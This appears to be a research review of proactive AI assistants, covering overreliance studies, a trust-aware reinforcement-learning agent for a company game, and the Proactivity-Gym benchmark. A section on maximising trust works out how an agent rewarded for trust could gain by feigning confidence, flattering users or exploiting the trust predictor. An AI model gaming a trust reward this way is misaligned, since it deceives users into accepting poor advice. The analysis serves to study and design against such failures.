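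This calculation is rough, since people probably skipped the AI on questions they could answer. It also compares two separate studies, because Marcoccia and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to requested or automatic advice within one experiment. Still, the calculation suggests that unrequested help could cause more mistakes by exposing people to more wrong advice, even if it doesn't make them more gullible. The gap in exposure could be much larger in everyday use, since few people ask an assistant about 88% of their decisions.

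The advice was also nearly always wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people would have accepted correct answers more often. Some newer models often correctly answered all but the hardest of these questions. A better experiment would randomly assign people to requested or automatic advice, mix right and wrong suggestions, and record which suggestions each person saw. No published experiment seems to do all of this with an assistant that chooses when to offer advice.

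In one of the earlier studies in the series, when nothing was at stake, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 among people without AI and 76 among those who could request the AI's wrong answers. Unrequested advice can also raise confidence. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive either advice on their event plans or no advice, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

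The researchers had also removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who chose to get the advice, or relied on it more, wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step. An unrequested draft could easily cause the same problem, because a fluent and nearly complete answer gives the reader little reason to look for gaps.

Professional expertise protects people only a little against wrong advice. In a study of decisions about tutoring, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when an AI label was wrong, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and laypeople 76%. Both figures include mistakes that people would have made anyway, but participants without AI made significantly fewer mistakes. Research on radiologists has found that experienced ones are less easily misled by wrong AI advice than novices, but more likely to ignore correct advice.

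Studies of writing and coding provide less evidence about overreliance. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story, sometimes with an AI suggestion beside the text box. People who got a complete answer wrote text that resembled it more closely. But all the suggestions were accurate, so the overlap shows that they influenced people's writing, not that people relied on them too much. The coding experiments described earlier measured finished code or developers' opinions, not how often people accepted bad suggestions.

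### An assistant that detects difficulty

Proactive assistants are supposed to help only the people who need it. If this works, users might get less unnecessary advice, but they might also come to expect help whenever they struggle. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) built such an assistant for online surveys and tested it with 32 people recruited at a university.

Participants answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, such as how a turbocharger works. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with mental strain. The software also recorded how often the mouse changed vertical direction and how long it stayed still. It combined these signals with each question's known difficulty to produce two estimates of strain, one from the skin and one from the mouse. If the higher estimate exceeded a threshold, the software displayed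 a message offering help. Participants who accepted could select any part of the question, and a small language model, Llama 2 7B, explained it.

Everyone began with 20 questions that tuned the estimates to the individual. They then answered three more sets of 20, in random order, with three versions of the assistant. All three started from the same threshold of 12. The "aligned" version adjusted it after every question:

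| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help offered | +1 | −4 |
| Help offered and accepted | −1 | −2 |
| Help offered and declined | +4 | +2 |

A lower threshold makes the next offer more likely. The "misaligned" version reversed every sign, so it offered more help to people who didn't want it. The third version changed the threshold at random. These were the results:

| | Aligned | Misaligned | Random |
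|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| Offers per 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Offers accepted per 20 questions | 9.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Average acceptance rate | 68% | 39% | 44% |

The aligned version was significantly better on accuracy and acceptance, and participants rated it as more dependable and more concerned with their interests. It missed around a fifth of the moments when people said they needed help, while the other versions missed more than two-fifths.

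Liu and colleagues also compare the 62% with the 41% that people scored on the first 20 questions, before any help. This comparison is less informative because those questions always came first, so people may have improved with practice. Comparing the three versions is fairer but doesn't isolate the effect of timing. People accepted about three more explanations with the aligned version, so they may have done better because they got more help.

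The rules themselves also affected the acceptance rate. The aligned version made fewer offers to people who declined and more to people who accepted, while the misaligned version did the opposite, so acceptance rates would differ even if people judged each offer the same way. The assistant also adjusted its threshold using the correct answers, which it wouldn't have in ordinary use.

In interviews, some participants described waiting for help. One said of a later set of questions, "I kept waiting for it", and another felt frustrated when the help didn't come. A third was "chilling because I knew the AI would help me anyway". Of the 32 participants, 22 preferred the assistant to take the initiative, and only three wanted more control over when it offered help.

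The recorded times don't confirm that people waited for help. Participants took an average of 17.7 minutes with the aligned version, 18.4 with the misaligned one and 14.6 with the random one, but times varied so much between people that the differences weren't significant. Even a clear difference could have come from time spent reading the explanations. Researchers could detect waiting by measuring how long people do nothing before an offer appears, and whether this gets longer over the session.

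The assistant may even have encouraged users to wait for help. It treats a still mouse as one sign of difficulty, so waiting could trigger an offer, and each accepted offer lowers the threshold for the next. A better design might slowly raise the threshold for users who accept every offer, to find out whether they can manage alone.

The study didn't measure overreliance directly. The researchers didn't record whether each explanation was right, and no group could request help whenever they wanted it. People may have accepted more offers because the help was well timed, because they had stopped trying, or both.

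### Remedies and their costs

Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Among the studies they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect.

Asking users for their own answer before showing the AI's is probably the best-known remedy. It was one of three designs that together reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, but it doesn't always work. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people answered first and then read why the AI preferred its choice to an alternative. They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who got a conventional explanation. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was even worse, which may have made the AI's choice look good by comparison.

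*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that answering before seeing advice also slows people down. Its researchers expected time pressure to increase overreliance mainly when advice comes before the user's answer. An assistant could avoid some of the delay by pointing out a problem but holding back its solution. For example, it could mention a calendar clash, let the user choose a new slot, and step in only if a key colleague is away. This is still proactive, and it gives the user a chance to form a view. That might be a reason to prefer notifying to suggesting, although the robot experiments couldn't test this because the advice in them was never wrong.

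Delaying the advice is simpler but wastes time. A 30-second wait before each of 24 suggestions adds 12 minutes, and the user waits as long for good advice as for bad. Showing advice only on request avoids the wait, but then the assistant no longer volunteers help. A small notice that help is available may be a reasonable compromise, since the user still decides whether to read the suggestion.

Showing uncertainty takes less time, but the evidence for it is inconsistent. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Questions meant to make people reflect didn't stop them from following wrong advice. In the meal experiment, a message stating the AI's confidence when it was uncertain made no significant difference. *Is That Clear?* also cites evidence that people rely less on a chatbot's answer when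 it uses wording such as "I'm not sure", but that evidence comes from help people had requested. All of these approaches depend on the model being uncertain at the right times, because a confident mistake is more persuasive if the assistant usually admits its doubts.

Explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. Links to sources seem more promising because they make advice easier to check. A calendar assistant, for example, could show everyone's availability next to the proposed slot.

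An assistant can also give advice less often. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised people on every financial decision with one that stayed silent on some. When the AI gave less advice, people who considered themselves experts became more likely to accept it, apparently because they had less to evaluate. Others tended to accept less of it. The advice was always appropriate, so higher acceptance was an improvement in this experiment, but it would be harmful if the advice were wrong.

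Raising the stakes helped in the film experiments. When the AI automatically showed wrong answers, the chance of losing 10 cents raised the share of correct responses from 7% to 14%, still only about half the share people got right without AI. An assistant could remind users of the consequences of a mistake before they accept something important, such as a change to a client meeting.

These remedies can make an assistant less pleasant to use. In the meal experiment, people found the three designs that reduced overreliance more complex than immediate suggestions. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the designs reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%, but these people trusted and liked them less than immediate suggestions. Among people who enjoy such work less, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and ratings hardly changed. A company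 that chose between designs by user satisfaction alone could therefore drop a remedy because of complaints from the people it helped most.

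## Assistants that estimate trust and adapt to it

Most of the remedies for overreliance treat every user alike, but someone who ignores good advice needs different treatment from someone who accepts everything. An assistant might serve both better if it could tell how much each trusts it. Matthias Kraus and his colleagues, who ran the nesting box experiment, later built an assistant that estimates a user's trust and takes it into account when deciding how much initiative to take.

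### The feedback loop

Such an assistant estimates the user's current trust from what they do, decides how much initiative to take, and updates its estimate based on how they respond. Suppose a user has reversed two of the last three changes the calendar assistant made. The assistant estimates that their trust is low, so when it finds another clash, it proposes a new time instead of moving the meeting. If the user accepts the proposal, the assistant raises its estimate a little.

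The second step is the hardest, because behaviour is an imperfect guide to trust. The user may have reversed those changes because their plans changed. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* recommends keeping guesses about trust separate from facts, such as an explicit instruction to ask before moving client meetings. It also suggests treating how much the user lets the assistant do on its own as a rough sign of trust. If a developer used to let an agent edit test code freely but starts reviewing those edits after repeated errors, their trust has probably fallen.

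Earlier proactive assistants chose their level of initiative without estimating trust. CALO, an office assistant, weighed factors such as urgency and the harm an error or interruption could do, then followed fixed rules. In *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2023) argue that such rules take a lot of work to write and may not suit other tasks or users. They wanted an assistant that could learn from data when to step in.

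### The company game

Before collecting the data, the group ran the household robot study to look for evidence that adapting to trust made sense. Kraus concludes from it that trust may be a useful criterion. But even the robot whose level varied never estimated anyone's trust, so the study couldn't show whether estimating it would help.

An assistant that learns also needs examples of people working with proactive software, along with ratings of how much they trusted it. No existing collection of dialogues had both, so Kraus, Wagner and Minker (2022) made one, *ProDial*, using an online game in which the player runs a company that makes electric cars. The player makes twelve decisions, such as which manager to hire, which bank to use and what to research. Each decision has three to five options, and the points for an option depend on earlier choices.

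An assistant called Nao stepped in during one randomly chosen decision out of every three, by notifying the player, making a suggestion or acting for the player. Players could also ask Nao for advice at any time. After every third decision, they saw their score and rated their trust in Nao from 1 to 5.

The 308 players, all native German speakers recruited through a crowdworking site, produced 3,696 exchanges. Each player rated their trust only four times, and the researchers copied each rating to the three exchanges before it. The dataset therefore contains 1,232 separate trust ratings, and readers cannot tell from a rating which of its three exchanges raised or lowered the player's trust.

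Just over half of the exchanges were rated "high" or "very high" for trust, while 11% were rated below neutral even though Nao's advice was always right. Nao's level of initiative made no significant difference to trust (p = .40), which is a problem for a project that aims to maintain trust by choosing the right level. Kraus and colleagues point out that Nao chose its level at random, regardless of the player or the situation. If each level suited some players and annoyed others, the effects could have cancelled out.

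### Predicting trust

The group had already used these data in 2021 to build a program that predicts a player's trust at each decision, measured as a rounded average of the player's ratings for trust, competence, reliability and predictability. Some of its 57 inputs describe the player, including age, gender, personality, management experience and general tendency to trust machines. The others describe the interaction, including Nao's level of initiative, the points scored, the time taken and whether the player asked for advice, along with averages of these over the last three exchanges and over the whole game so far.

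The researchers compared three kinds of model, and a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, had the best F1 score. Kraus reports these results for players the model hadn't encountered in training:

| Inputs | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Personal and interaction | 0.415 |
| Personal only | 0.332 |
| Interaction only | 0.256 |
| None (random guessing) | 0.200 |

The score rises to 0.533 if exchanges from the same player can appear in both the training and test data. Kraus considers the lower score too pessimistic because the collection is so small. But the higher score is probably too optimistic, since the model could partly recognise players from their personal details and repeat their ratings from the training data. The task is harder with a new user, for whom an assistant has no earlier ratings.

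For new players, the model's prediction was within one level of the right answer 87% of the time. Because most ratings were in the middle of the scale, a program that always guessed "high" would be within one level of the original trust ratings 89% of the time. The comparison is approximate, because the model predicts an average of four ratings instead of trust alone. The model's advantage is that it can recognise some of the rare cases of very low or very high trust, which a constant guess would always miss.

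The personal inputs were more useful than the interaction inputs, even though the personal inputs don't change during the game. The model is therefore better at identifying people who tend to trust machines than at detecting changes in a person's trust. Detecting these changes matters more for an adaptive assistant, because it has to determine whether the user welcomed its last action.

### A simulated user

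The group planned to train an assistant by trial and error over 25,000 games, far more than they could ask people to play. *Development of a Trust-Aware User Simulator for Statistical Proactive Dialog Modeling* (Kraus, Riekenbrauck and Minker, 2023) describes the simulated players they used instead.

The simulator creates a player by drawing an age, a gender, personality traits and attitudes from distributions based on the real players. It then classifies the player as high or low on three traits (management experience, tendency to trust machines and affinity for technology), which gives eight types. At each decision, it draws the player's behaviour from what real players of that type did when Nao took the same step. This includes whether the player asks for advice, how long they take and how many points they score. The trust predictor then estimates how much the player would trust Nao.

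If the simulator has fewer than ten real examples to draw on, it ignores the player's type and uses everyone's data. This must happen often, because Nao stepped in only 1,173 times in the real games. Spread over 288 combinations of eight types, twelve decisions and three proactive levels, that averages about four examples each. So when Nao steps in, the simulated players differ less from one another than their long list of traits suggests.

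Kraus and colleagues compared this version with one that grouped decisions by their number of options. They measured how far simulated behaviour differed from real behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is 0 when the probability distributions P and Q are identical. The versions scored 0.172 and 0.178, not a significant difference, and the group used the first. The divergence has no upper limit, although the researchers describe it as running from 0 to 1, so 0.172 doesn't mean the simulation was 17% wrong. They also tested the simulator on the same games they had built it from, which is easier than predicting new players.

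### An agent that learns when to step in

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions lead to the highest total. Kraus and colleagues used this method to train an agent to play Nao's part. Before each decision, the agent receives its state, which has five parts: the number of the decision, how many options it has, the latest trust estimate, the points from the previous decision, and how long that decision took. The agent then waits, notifies, suggests or acts. There are about 90,000 possible states (12 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 100).

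The reward has three parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Estimated trust | 20, 10, 0, −10 or −20 for trust of 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 |
| Task success | 15 for an above-average score on that decision, 10 for an average score, 5 for a below-average score, 0 for the minimum |
| Efficiency | 10 if the player takes no longer than average, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the agent must choose between notifying the player and acting. If it acts, the player quickly gets an above-average score but resents losing control, and trust ends at 2. If it notifies, the player takes longer and gets an average score, but trust ends at 4.

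| | Notify | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 10 | 15 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 10 |
| Total without trust | 10 | 25 |
| Estimated trust | 10 | −10 |
| Total with trust | 20 | 15 |

The agent would act if its reward ignored trust, but including trust makes notifying the better choice. Acting earns 15 more points before trust is counted, and each level of trust is worth 10 points, so notifying is better only if it leaves trust more than 1.5 levels higher than acting does. If acting left trust at 3, the agent would earn 25 points and should act.

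The agent also counts rewards from later decisions, reduced by 1% for each decision of delay. If an unwelcome step lowered trust by one level for four decisions, the agent would lose about 10 + 9.9 + 9.8 + 9.7 = 39.4 points. A lasting loss of trust can therefore outweigh a large immediate gain, like the loss of later acceptance in the calendar example.

The researchers compared the trained agent with four simple ones that always used the same level of initiative. They also included an agent with 15 fixed rules, one for each combination of trust estimate and number of options. More than a billion such rule sets are possible, so Kraus generated 100 at random and picked the one that produced the highest trust while still performing adequately. Each agent played 500 games with the same simulated players:

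| Agent | Points per second | Estimated trust (1–5) | "Cooperation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 0.359 | 3.10 | 1.14 |
| Fixed rules | 0.318 | 3.14 | 1.05 |
| Always acts | 0.389 | 2.46 | 0.97 |
| Always waits | 0.292 | 3.18 | 0.96 |
| Always suggests | 0.302 | 2.97 | 0.92 |
| Always notifies | 0.296 | 3.01 | 0.91 |

The trained agent scored significantly higher than every other agent on "cooperation", which is points per second multiplied by trust. Players scored more points with it than with any other agent except the one that always acted, and its trust score wasn't significantly lower than that of the agent that always waited.

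The trained agent waited in 23% of decisions, notified in 38%, suggested in 14% and acted in 25%. It mostly waited or suggested when a decision had three options, and mostly notified or acted when there were four or five. It also acted more often when estimated trust was higher, from 13% of the time after an estimate of 2 to 37% after an estimate of 4.

These results show that the method works in the simulation, but they are weak evidence about people. The same trust predictor supplied part of the agent's reward during training and the trust scores in the test. If the agent had learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes, the test would have counted this as success.

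The trained agent volunteered help in 77% of decisions, whereas Nao did so in about a third. The researchers had limited Nao because more frequent help seemed "unrealistic and annoying". No real player had encountered an assistant that stepped in as often as the trained agent, or one that always did, so the trust scores for both are extrapolations.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the trust estimate contributed, because the baselines didn't include an agent trained the same way without information about trust. Such an agent might have learned to act nearly all the time, or done almost as well by using the number of options.

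### Proactivity-Gym

Proactivity-Gym, the benchmark from *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, tests agents based on language models. It is much broader than the company game, which has twelve decisions and one kind of help. Its ten scenarios each last seven to ten simulated days and cover areas such as travel, finance, health and shopping. They contain 124 tasks in total, although some come up only if the agent has taken an earlier step.

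Each scenario has three versions of the user, called personas, who differ in how much they delegate to the agent. In one scenario, Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent should discover that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable, which brings the total to £160, and prepare a purchase plan. The "Reviewer" wants to approve the plan before the agent saves it. The "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but not place the order, and the "Operator" lets it place the £160 order. Fixed rules determine whether the simulated user approves a request, and a language model writes the user's reply.

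Oh and colleagues tested nine models in 23 combinations of model and agent software, with 90 runs for each combination. They scored task capability from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent identified what the user needed and did the work well. They also measured how often the agent chose the level of initiative the user wanted. Finally, two language models rated how far the user would trust the agent, using the five components of trust from Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire. These are the averages for four of the models:

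| Model | Task capability | Matched the preferred level | Judged trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 52.4% | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 42.1% | 1.85 |

Opus 5 was more than three times as capable as the smallest model, but it matched the user's preferred level only about 10 percentage points more often. More reasoning also did little to improve the match rate. The main tests ran without it. When the researchers gave GPT 5.6 Sol the maximum amount of reasoning in one setup, its capability rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but its match rate rose only from 51.2% to 53.9%.

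The judges' trust ratings correlated strongly with the agent's capability (r = 0.70), which accounts for about half of their variation, and only weakly with whether the agent went as far as the user wanted (r = 0.23), which accounts for about 5%. In the researchers' other study, by contrast, the 30 people lost trust sharply when an agent ignored instructions about approval.

The judges seem to have largely overlooked oversteps, but the comparison with people isn't quite fair. The people read logs in which the quality of the work was constant and mainly the agent's obedience varied. In the gym, some agents could barely do the tasks, which would lower anyone's trust in them. Many of the mismatches also weren't oversteps. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, it failed to make a valid attempt in 77% of cases, and even Opus 5 failed in 46%. People in the other study were more forgiving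 of needless questions than of unapproved actions, so some of the judges' leniency may be reasonable. Giving the judges the same logs the people read would test this more directly.

The two judges mostly agreed, but they could miss the same problems. If a developer used their ratings as a reward, an agent could raise its score by becoming more capable while still ignoring what the user had said about approval.

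### The objection to maximising trust

An assistant rewarded for high user trust could learn to seem trustworthy without becoming more reliable. To stay calibrated, trust sometimes has to fall, for example when the assistant takes on a task it does badly, but a reward for trust penalises the assistant for telling users that it does the task badly.

The reward from the company game illustrates the problem. Suppose the assistant's advice is poor and the assistant is unsure of it. If it admits its doubts, the player thinks for longer and makes an above-average choice, but trust is only 3. The assistant earns 15 points for success and nothing for trust or efficiency. If it sounds confident, the player quickly accepts the poor advice and trust is 4. The assistant then earns 25 points: 5 for success, 10 for efficiency and 10 for trust.

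If the player discovered the mistake and trust fell to 2, the confident agent would earn only 5 points. With a probability q of discovery, its expected reward is 25 − 20q, so false confidence earns more on average whenever q is below 0.5. Users of a real assistant may never learn that a better slot was available for their meeting, so q could often be low.

The trained agent couldn't learn this trick, because it chose only when to step in and its advice was always right. But Kraus reports that rewarding trust alone can produce an unhelpful assistant: an agent trained only to raise trust learned never to volunteer help. The predictor estimated that players trusted this agent most, but an assistant that always waited also led to the lowest scores in the game. A language-model agent has many more ways to influence trust, including flattery and persuasive apologies, and some would be harder to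 notice than silence.

A reward for trust isn't always harmful. Some players gave Nao low ratings although it never made a mistake, so higher ratings would have been more accurate. But the reward is the same whether or not the extra trust is deserved.

Designers could reward appropriate reliance instead of trust. The agent could gain 10 points when the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, and lose 10 when the user rejects right advice or accepts wrong advice. In the example above, admitting doubt would earn 10 + 15 = 25 points, while false confidence would earn −10 + 5 + 10 = 5. However, this requires knowing whether the advice was right, which is easy in a game but often impossible with a calendar. The agent could also collect points by making obviously bad suggestions for the user to reject. Designers could prevent this by penalising inappropriate reliance without rewarding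 rejected advice.

Designers could also leave trust out of the reward and use it only to limit initiative. If estimated trust were low, the assistant could notify the user but not act. If it were high, the assistant would still need the user's permission and a good record before it could do more. This would give the assistant less reason to seek trust, but an assistant rewarded for finishing tasks quickly would still benefit from keeping trust high enough to avoid the limit.

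The company game experiments tested neither reply. Because Nao was always right, accepting its advice was always appropriate, so appropriate reliance and blind acceptance look the same in the data. The agent with fixed rules did use trust to choose its level, but Kraus selected those rules largely because they produced high trust. Proactivity-Gym doesn't test the replies either, because it compares existing agents, none of which were trained with these alternative rewards. A good test would randomly assign real people to assistants that are sometimes wrong and were trained with different rewards, then count how often people follow the good and bad advice.

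### The privacy cost

An assistant that estimates trust has to collect information about the user that it may not need for the task. In the company game, players filled in a questionnaire about their personality and attitudes before they began. Kraus acknowledges that some of this information is hard to get in ordinary use and suggests asking for it or collecting it implicitly. Implicit collection saves the user time but is more invasive. A calendar assistant, for example, would infer someone's personality from their appointments and messages, possibly without their knowledge.

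Leaving out the personal information would protect privacy, but without it the trust predictor did little better than random guessing for new players. Better behavioural data might partly make up for this, but would require closer monitoring. For example, the survey assistant that estimated mental strain needed electrodes on people's fingers and a record of their mouse movements.

Age and gender had no significant relationship with trust in the *ProDial* data, so an assistant could probably do without them. Of the personal details, the player's general tendency to trust machines correlated most strongly with trust (r = 0.32). The researchers measured this tendency with a few direct questions, and asking them would be less intrusive than inferring a whole personality profile.

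The trust estimate is sensitive data because a company could use it to tell when someone is least likely to question a recommendation, including one that makes the company money. Storing the estimate on the user's device and deleting it regularly would reduce this risk, as would letting the user inspect and correct it.

Permission settings are a less intrusive way to estimate trust, because users choose them deliberately and the assistant needs them anyway. But they are an imperfect guide. Someone who thinks the assistant is excellent may still require approval for every client meeting because their boss insists on it.
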